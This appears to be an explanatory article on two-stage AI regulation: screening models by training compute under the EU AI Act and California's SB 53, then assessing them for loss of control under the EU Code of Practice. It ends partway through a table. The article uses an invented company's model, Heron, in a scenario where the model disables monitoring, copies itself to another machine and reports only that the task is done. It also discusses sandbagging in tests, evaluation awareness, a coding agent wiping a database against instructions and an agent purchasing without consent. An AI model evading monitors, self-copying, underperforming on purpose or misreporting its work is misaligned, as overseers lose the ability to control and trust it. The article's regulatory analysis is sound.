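# Two-stage AI regulation: selecting models by training compute, then assessing them for loss of control

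## What a two-stage rule is, and what each stage can know

Two-stage AI regulation uses a simple test to select powerful AI models for a more demanding examination. In the main laws of this kind, the test is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The examination covers several dangers, including the possibility that people could lose control of the model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, sets it at 10^26. The two laws have very different requirements for models above their thresholds.

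The screening stage of a two-stage rule determines which models or developers the rule covers. The assessment stage specifies who must assess a covered model, what they must find out, and what happens depending on the result.

Regulators used two-stage rules before applying them to AI. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a fuller study only if it does. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. A crude measure is tolerable in these cases because it only triggers a closer look. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the less costly and more provisional the duties it triggers should be.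 *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise treats the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly so that the model predicts its data better. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

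Compute here means the total number of operations performed, not the number per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that pace, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU line, so developers use thousands at once.

Nobody has to watch the chips to get a decent figure. For most language models a short formula is enough:

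C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training procedure uses about four more to work out how to correct it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula as one way for developers to estimate training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, explains that for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters active for each token. Such a model can therefore have very many parameters in total but use fairly little compute in training.

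A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the dimensions of a mid-sized model in Meta's Llama 3 family, has an estimated training compute of 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3×10^24, which is below both legal thresholds. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8×10^25 for that model, almost four times the EU threshold but well short of California's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports the same figure. The smaller model would have crossed the EU threshold with about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would have needed about 41 trillion to reach California's.

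A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so the screening stage can finish before there is a model to test. But these quantities don't show what the training text contained or what behaviour the developer rewarded.

### Loss of control, and what it takes

Loss of control means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That wording follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out the AI Act's duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

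The two definitions differ widely. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, notes that on a literal reading of the Code, loss of control has already happened. Its example is a coding agent that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. They call these small failures "deviation" and reserve "loss of control" for events with damage above roughly $1.4 billion. That seems a sensible way to define a catastrophe, but the small failures are much of the evidence available to an assessor, and Stix and colleagues allow that some of them could be early warnings.

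Loss of control can also happen slowly. People might hand over one decision after another until nobody exercises real oversight, even if no model ever resists anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes a quick takeover from an accumulation of weaknesses over years. Testing one model is a poor way to find the slow kinds, since much of their cause lies in how a whole society uses many models. The assessment stage therefore mainly addresses active loss of control.

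According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires a model with the capability and the disposition to cause it, and a setting that gives the model the opportunity. Capability is what a model can do when it tries or when someone makes it try. Disposition is what it tends to do when it has the choice; EU texts and much of the research literature call this "propensity". An affordance is something the model's setting lets it do, such as use tools or reach the internet.

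A shopping case that Stix and colleagues mention shows the difference between a capability, a disposition and an affordance. A user told Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest version of a product. Operator bought it without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get the user's consent before a purchase. Being able to complete an online checkout is a capability. Going ahead without asking is a disposition, or at least an instance of one. The affordance is access to a shop and a means of paying. Removing the payment card would prevent the purchase without changing the model, while training the agent until it always asks would change its disposition but leave it just as able to buy things.

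The same case shows why disposition is harder to establish than capability. One completed purchase proves that the agent can buy, but not how often or in what circumstances it would skip the question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the study of propensities as finding out how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine control. "How often" is a rate across many situations, and an assessor can sample only some of them.

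### What compute is evidence of

The argument for screening by compute rests on a series of correlations that Heim and Koessler set out. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, a measure of their prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk because they can do more damage and people will rely on them for more tasks.

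The link from compute to loss is fairly smooth and follows regularities that researchers call "scaling laws". The other links are rougher. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on things other than the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute, call it a "very crude proxy" for risk.

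In the chain, a model's disposition, or what it tends to do, matters only because it makes capability more or less dangerous. Two models trained with equal compute can have completely different dispositions. As the Llama Team describe, a model fresh from pre-training, the long run of next-word prediction that uses most of the compute, knows a great deal but does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Post-training, a series of shorter rounds with human feedback, changes that. Meta released the 405-billion-parameter model in both forms, each with the same 3.8×10^25 FLOP of pre-training. Heim and Koessler estimate that, as of 2024, such later tuning usually uses around 1% as much compute as pre-training. A developer could use that 1% to make a model cautious or reckless, and the compute count would be the same.

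A model can also end up with a disposition its developer never chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a simple game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. They could have moved the coin around during training without using more compute, and this could have produced an agent with a different goal.

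Training compute may be indirectly connected to disposition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that training rewards by mistake. If that holds, high compute would be a weak warning sign about disposition too. It still wouldn't help tell two large models apart, which the assessment stage is meant to do.

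An assessor can examine the model itself, mainly through model evaluations, which test its capabilities, dispositions or effects. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists the difficulties: no standard method exists, small changes in wording can shift the results, and showing that a model has a capability is far easier than showing that it lacks one. Tests of disposition have a further problem, evaluation awareness: a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently. The assessment stage can therefore provide information that the compute screen cannot, but later, at greater expense and with less certainty.

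### The arithmetic of two stages

A dangerous model gets caught only if the screen selects it and the assessment then recognises the danger. As shares:

share caught = share of dangerous models selected × share of those recognised

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the screen selects 95% of dangerous models and the assessment recognises half of those. Out of 200 dangerous models, the screen would select 190 and the assessment would recognise 95, so the rule would catch a share of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Of the 105 it missed, 10 would be below the compute threshold and 95 would have been assessed but not recognised as dangerous.

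If the screen were perfect, the share caught would rise to 0.5, a gain of five models. Raising the assessment from 0.5 to 0.8 instead, with the screen unchanged, would bring the share to 0.76, a gain of 57 models. No improvement to the screen can raise the total share caught above the share the assessment catches among the models it examines.

Which stage needs fixing depends on which value is low. If the two values were swapped, the product would still be 0.475, but the screen would be the stage to fix. The weaker stage may also differ from one danger to another. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a leading language model, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that specialised biology models could be dangerous at a scale no practical threshold would catch. The screen therefore looks like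 the weaker stage for such models. For loss of control, where the danger comes from broad capability combined with a bad disposition, the assessment is more doubtful than the screen.

Raising one factor can also lower the other. A lower threshold selects more models, and if the number of competent assessors stays the same, each model gets less attention. Suppose a lower threshold selects every dangerous model, but the extra load cuts recognition from 0.5 to 0.45. The share caught then falls from 0.475 to 0.45. The formula also leaves out the resources spent examining harmless models, and it assumes that somebody acts on what the assessment finds. If that happened only eight times in ten, the original 0.475 would fall to 0.38.

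### Compute thresholds before 2025

The first compute threshold to take effect was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the US government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and what they had found in red-teaming, which is testing in which people play the attacker. The order's list of dangers already included models evading human control through deception. The order required companies to report but gave the government no power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

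The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and imposes heavier duties on developers of models above it, including evaluating the models and mitigating systemic risks.

California nearly adopted a stricter rule than either. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzes the bill with the amendments proposed that June. The bill would have selected models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million on optimistic assumptions, so a model could have exceeded the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, and falling chip prices would have made that more common.

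The bill paired its screen with a substantive assessment stage. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", which covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own. The bill would have barred commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2028 it would have required an accredited outside auditor to certify compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and California had no law of this kind until SB 53 a year later.

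## How the EU selects models and what it then requires

The EU's screening stage is meant to find models with "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP of compute, and the law then treats it as a model with systemic risk. The model's provider must assess and reduce the risks, wherever it is based. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

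The 10^25 FLOP threshold matters only for general-purpose models. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests a rough test: a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. But the classification ultimately depends on how broad the model's capabilities are. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather is not general-purpose, so the systemic-risk rules would not apply to it, however much compute it used. This exclusion probably misses little of the loss-of-control risk, since that risk comes mostly from broad capability.

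Larkfield, an invented American company, plans to train a language model called Heron and sell access to it in Europe. Heron will have 300 billion parameters and be trained on 20 trillion tokens, so the formula 6 × N × D gives 3.6×10^25 FLOP for pre-training. The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Larkfield can use this to check the first figure. With 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and 40% utilisation, pre-training would take about 53 days.

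### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that its model will cross it. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins. Larkfield therefore has to notify the Commission while it is still planning Heron. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

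The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in the estimate. Heron's total will be about 4×10^25 FLOP, so even 30% less, 2.8×10^25, would be well above the 10^25 threshold. But a developer that expects to use 8×10^24 FLOP could stay within the tolerance and still end up over the threshold, at 1.04×10^25. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore asks developers who start below the threshold to keep tracking their compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

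All of these figures come from the developers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the think tank The Future Society and others complain in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about compute.

The numbers used to select models had not changed by April 2026. The European Commission's published answers to common questions still gave a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a two-week notification deadline and, for companies that modify someone else's model, a threshold of one third of the original compute. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that the EU amended the Act in 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the amendments postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems,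 which are a separate part of the Act. The Commission can also change the compute threshold through secondary legislation.

### Which operations count

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training text written by another model). If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on only the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten.

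Suppose Larkfield has an older model with 200 billion parameters write 5 trillion tokens and keeps 1 trillion of them for Heron's training data. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion, or 2×10^24 FLOP. Post-training adds another 2×10^24. With invented figures for the rest of the project, the account looks like this:

| Work | FLOP | Counts towards the threshold? |
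|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Heron | 3.6×10^25 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded text | 2×10^24 | Yes |
| Post-training | 2×10^24 | Yes |
| Training the older model that wrote the synthetic data | 1.5×10^25 | No |
| Experiments that failed but taught the staff something | 5×10^24 | No |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | 1×10^23 | No |

The counted total is 4×10^25 FLOP, and about 2×10^25 is not counted. Leaving out evaluations makes sense, because otherwise a developer near the threshold would have a reason to test less. The exclusion for the older model is harder to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model can gain much of its ability. The developer counts the compute for producing private outputs but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

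### When another company modifies the model

Everything Larkfield does to Heron after pre-training starts, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If Larkfield makes the parameters available for download, other companies can train Heron further. The Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the company used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

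A third of Heron's training compute is 1.3×10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore use 1.2×10^25 FLOP to modify Heron, which would put a new model over the EU threshold, and still count as only a user of Larkfield's model. Oddly, the limit is about four times lower if the company can neither find out nor estimate how much compute Heron took, because it is then a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

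Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either limit. Heim and Koessler estimate that it takes 1% of pre-training compute, which for Heron would be 3.6×10^23 FLOP, or about 1/37 of the normal limit. Yet that much fine-tuning can be enough to change how a model behaves. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its test and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The one-third rule assumes that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Code of Practice partly requires this. Given how a provider releases a model, its safeguards must be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove its restrictions. So if Larkfield publishes Heron's parameters, it keeps much of the responsibility for what others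 could do to the model with little compute.

### Exceptions above and below the line

Larkfield can use its notification to argue that Heron, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it carries the burden of proof. It would most naturally argue that Heron's capabilities will fall short of those of the most advanced models, and it could support this with actual or forecast benchmark results. This would be hard to prove for a model at four times the threshold, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, so an argument that fails today could succeed for an identical model in a few years.

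Larkfield cannot argue that its safeguards make Heron safe. In the Commission's view, a capable model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that its provider must keep assessing. Larkfield probably cannot argue that Heron has a good disposition either, since the Code treats fine-tuning a model's behaviour as a safeguard. A provider that files an argument keeps all its duties until the Commission tells it that the argument has been accepted, and it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

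The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives examples of these criteria: the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it has access to. Autonomy and tools both bear on loss of control, but the examples don't include the model's disposition. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only for new reasons.

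This power makes the EU's screen less mechanical than a compute threshold alone. It still depends on the Commission or the panel noticing models below the threshold, because providers have to notify the Commission only about models above it.

### Binding duties and the voluntary Code

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 of the Act imposes four duties on its provider, which the European Commission sets out in its published answers:

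- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These duties are binding law. They are also very general, and none of them names loss of control.

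The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on its Safety and Security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A twenty-second company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had already refused to sign when the first 26 companies signed in August 2025, according to Euronews's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta was still not on the list a year later, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

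Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it complies with the Act. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may take their efforts into account when it sets a fine. But under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but its duties under Article 55 remain, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

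If Larkfield refused to sign the Code, it would have to tell the AI Office what it was doing instead and explain why that was adequate. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code, so the Code is the benchmark even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models. It is less clear how far such a company could depart from the Code, for instance by leaving dispositions out of its assessment, because the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

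### Identifying the risk

If Larkfield signs, it must first write a Framework, a policy for assessing and limiting systemic risks. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The Framework must include Larkfield's forecast of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now.

The Code then requires the provider to carry out a full assessment, at least before release. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it reduces them and repeats the assessment. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life.

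A signatory has to look for many kinds of systemic risk, but it must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Larkfield therefore has to assess Heron for loss of control even if Heron seems harmless.

The Code describes the other three risks mainly as things a model could help people do, whereas in loss of control the model itself may cause the harm. This affects how an assessor can test for loss of control, because tests for the other risks can start from what a malicious user would want from the model.

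Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk. Those most relevant to loss of control are:

| Capabilities | Dispositions ("propensities") | Affordances and setting |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving or manipulating people | Misalignment with human intent or values | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems |
| Operating autonomously and planning over long periods | A tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways | How closely people oversee the model |
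| Reasoning about itself, including recognising a test | Harmful resistance to changes in its goals | Weak security around the model's parameters |
| Evading human oversight | Seeking power | Interactions with other AI systems |
| Copying or improving itself, or altering the environment it runs in | Colluding with other AI systems | How the developer releases the model |
| Automating AI research | Acting without reasonable regard for the law | |

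The table closely follows the distinction between capability, disposition and affordance, and it is a reasonable checklist. However, the Code does not specify how the entries combine. For example, if a model can recognise a test, every result in the disposition column is less reliable, but the Code lists that ability like any other entry.

For each risk, Larkfield must also write scenarios. In one possible scenario for Heron, Larkfield's engineers use it as a coding agent with access to the company's computing cluster. The monitoring software keeps interrupting a long task, so Heron switches the monitoring off, copies itself to a second machine to continue the work, and reports only that the task is done. Testers can use this scenario to decide what to check, which here is whether Heron can copy itself, whether it would do so without an instruction, and whether its setting would let it.

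### Testing the model

Larkfield begins its analysis with evidence that doesn't depend on Heron, such as research papers, incident databases and interviews with experts. It then runs model evaluations, which must be at least state of the art.

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Other parts of the Code count against reading the "and/or" literally, which would let Larkfield test what Heron can do and ignore what it tends to do. The methods must suit the risk, the tests must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, and Larkfield will later have to describe Heron's propensities to the AI Office. A signatory that ran no propensity tests for loss of control would have a weak case that it had complied, but the Code does not say which propensity tests would be enough.

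It suggests methods instead, including red-teaming, simulations, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait so they can study it. In the scenario above, Larkfield could build a simulated cluster, give Heron a long coding task with an annoying monitor, and count how often Heron interferes with the monitor.

The tests must meet the standards of good experiments. The Code lists ways to show this, such as large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and a close reading of what the model did. Larkfield must also have grounds for thinking that the model's behaviour in the test predicts its behaviour outside it. For example, it could document how the simulated cluster differs from a real one. The testing teams also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

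### Elicitation and sandbagging

A model can do badly in a test of a task it is able to do, because the tester gave it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. Elicitation means getting a model to show the full range of what it can do. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods such as better prompts, more computing time per answer, additional tools and fine-tuning. Where appropriate, the testers should get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests.

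The same appendix requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during tests. Its example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. If Heron completed 17 of 40 self-copying tasks, Larkfield would need reasons to think that Heron had not deliberately failed some of the other 23. Larkfield could fine-tune Heron on similar tasks and see whether the score rose sharply.

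The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must match the skill of whoever might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and they must test the model as people will actually use it, with the same tools. The misuse standard works well for cyberattacks, where testers can try to be as good as a competent criminal group. It gives little guidance for loss of control, where there may be no one misusing the model, so the standard on actual use is more helpful there. If Larkfield plans to run Heron with access to its cluster, testing it in a plain chat window isn't enough.

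The Code's definition of elicitation covers propensities as well as capabilities, which is awkward because the two need different tests. Pushing a model to try its hardest is the right way to find out what it can do. But to find out what it tends to do, a tester needs it to behave as it would in ordinary use, and fine-tuning or forceful prompting can change that behaviour. A helpful-only Heron might copy itself whenever someone asked, which would prove that it can but reveal little about what the version Larkfield sells tends to do. Larkfield therefore needs to run both kinds of test, on different versions of the model.

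### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires Larkfield to supplement its own staff's evaluations with evaluations by qualified external evaluators. These evaluators must be independent, meaning that they don't depend on Larkfield financially and it doesn't control their conclusions. They get the access, information and time they need, and Larkfield may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

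The requirement for an outside evaluation has two exceptions. It doesn't apply if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It also doesn't apply if the company searches early enough for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. In the second case, the company must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

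The exception for a failed search is understandable in a field with few specialists. The European Commission says that the supply of external evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first. But companies could invoke the exception most often where outside help would be most useful, because people who test for hacking skills are easier to find than people who can establish whether a model would resist being shut down.

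After release, Larkfield must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to Heron's most capable version, its written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Larkfield can't punish evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow the rules on responsible disclosure. Its disclosure procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

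### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Larkfield must then use the results to estimate how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a matrix entry such as "unlikely, high impact". Nobody has good statistics on models escaping control on a large scale, so the AI Office will probably see mostly verbal estimates.

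The decision then depends on risk tiers, which Larkfield has to define in its Framework. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires measurable tiers for each of the four mandatory risks, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures.

Larkfield might define three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches tier 1 if it can carry out single steps of copying itself to an outside server, tier 2 if it can complete at least 20 of 40 full self-copying tasks without help, and tier 3 if it can do so without a monitoring system detecting it. Heron completes 17 of the 40, which would put it in tier 1. But the Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. If Larkfield sets the margin at five tasks, any model that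 completes 15 or more counts as tier 2, including Heron.

Larkfield chose every number in that example. The Code requires the company to justify its tiers but sets no values for them, so two signatories could test identical models and place them in different tiers.

Under the capability rule, a model's tier need not depend on its disposition. Suppose two versions of Heron both complete 17 tasks, but in the simulated cluster one switches off the monitor in 3% of runs and the other never does. If Larkfield's tiers use capabilities alone, both versions are in tier 2. The final decision must take into account all the information from the analysis, including the 3%, but that result doesn't have to change either version's tier. If Larkfield never ran the simulation, it wouldn't have the result to consider.

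Starting with capability makes sense because if a model clearly cannot copy itself or evade oversight, an assessor can rule out disasters that depend on those abilities without knowing anything about the model's disposition. Once a model has those abilities, the case for going ahead must rest on safeguards, disposition or both, yet the Code makes disposition an optional part of the tiers at that point.

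If Larkfield finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 forbids it to proceed with developing, releasing or using Heron until it has fixed the problem. It could restrict who gets access, add safeguards, or keep the model off the market. For example, it might remove the coding agent's access to the main cluster and use separate software to monitor it. It must then repeat the assessment. Another part of the Code requires protection against insider threats and counts AI models among the possible insiders, so Larkfield must also guard against Heron stealing its own parameters.

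The company itself decides whether to proceed. Under the Code, it should divide responsibility for the risk among those who run the risky work, those who monitor the risk, those who check the process, and a board or committee that oversees them. A company isn't presumed to have done this properly if the same executive monitors the risk and runs research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is mostly about this division, on the grounds that this is where companies most need clarification.

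### The lighter route for similar models

A full assessment of every model would be wasteful when a new one differs little from its predecessor. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" on a particular risk by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

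The new model must then pass a comparison with the reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different risk scenarios. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, although the company may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known differences, including in propensities, that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous.

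If a model passes for one risk, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give them free access after release. If it passes for every risk, the company also doesn't have to update the model's documentation every six months.

Heron would not qualify for the lighter route on loss of control if it scored clearly higher than Larkfield's earlier models on tests of autonomy. If Larkfield trained a cheaper successor a year later with 2×10^25 FLOP, and it scored slightly below Heron on every benchmark, the successor would probably qualify, provided Heron had passed its own assessment. That is sensible for capability, which is mostly what these benchmarks measure. But a difference in disposition blocks the lighter route only if somebody knows about it. If post-training had made the successor more inclined to evade monitoring, an outside evaluator might have discovered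 this, but the lighter route doesn't require one.

A second weakness of the rule is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without ever having gone through the Code's assessment. The company only has to know the model well and see no reason for concern. This problem should fade as new models outperform the older ones on benchmarks, because a company can't use an older model as the reference for a more capable one.

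### The Model Report

Larkfield puts its findings into a Model Report for the AI Office. It describes Heron's capabilities, propensities and affordances, explains how it intends the model to behave, and includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. Larkfield must also give a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. One such condition might be that an updated version of Heron completes 20 of the 40 self-copying tasks.

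The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If particular runs shaped Larkfield's view of a risk, it must supply those too. This is one of the more useful requirements in the Code. If a behaviour occurs in 3% of runs, five random samples have only about a 14% chance of including it, but the AI Office can ask for more, and 100 samples would raise that chance to about 95%.

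Larkfield must also give a six-month outlook on how it plans to develop Heron further and how later models may differ in capabilities and propensities. It must include any reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If there were none, it must explain which exception it used.

The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends its reasons for proceeding. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information from it.

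Larkfield must update the report when something seriously undermines its case for going ahead, such as an incident, new tools for the model or a better testing method. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. If Larkfield deliberately changes Heron in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed version.

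## How California and New York divide the same duties

Heron, the invented model that took about 4×10^25 FLOP, would go through the whole EU process but carry no duties in California, because the threshold in SB 53 is two and a half times that amount of compute. California also gives developers above its threshold far more freedom in how they assess their models. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, still selects models by size, but most of the duties it imposes are to publish information.

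### Compute first, then revenue

The first of SB 53's two screens is for compute. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, intending to use that much compute. Because the threshold counts integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, a developer can't avoid it by switching to a less demanding number format.

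The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and other material changes after the original run. Suppose Larkfield follows Heron with a model called Kestrel, which has 500 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 9×10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. Reinforcement learning adds 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.05×10^26 and makes Kestrel a frontier model. If Larkfield planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it was already a frontier developer when pre-training began.

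California's statute doesn't mention synthetic data, so Larkfield could argue for excluding the compute that another model used to write Kestrel's training text. The European Commission would count that compute. California also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. A company that used 4×10^25 FLOP to modify Kestrel would probably become the provider of a new model in the EU, but it probably wouldn't be a frontier developer in California, because that definition refers to the compute the company itself has used or intends to use. This is uncertain because the count for a frontier model includes the original training run.

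The second screen is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If Larkfield earned $300 million last year and its parent company earned another $250 million, Larkfield is a large frontier developer this year. The two groups have these duties:

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
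|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report on release | Yes | Yes |
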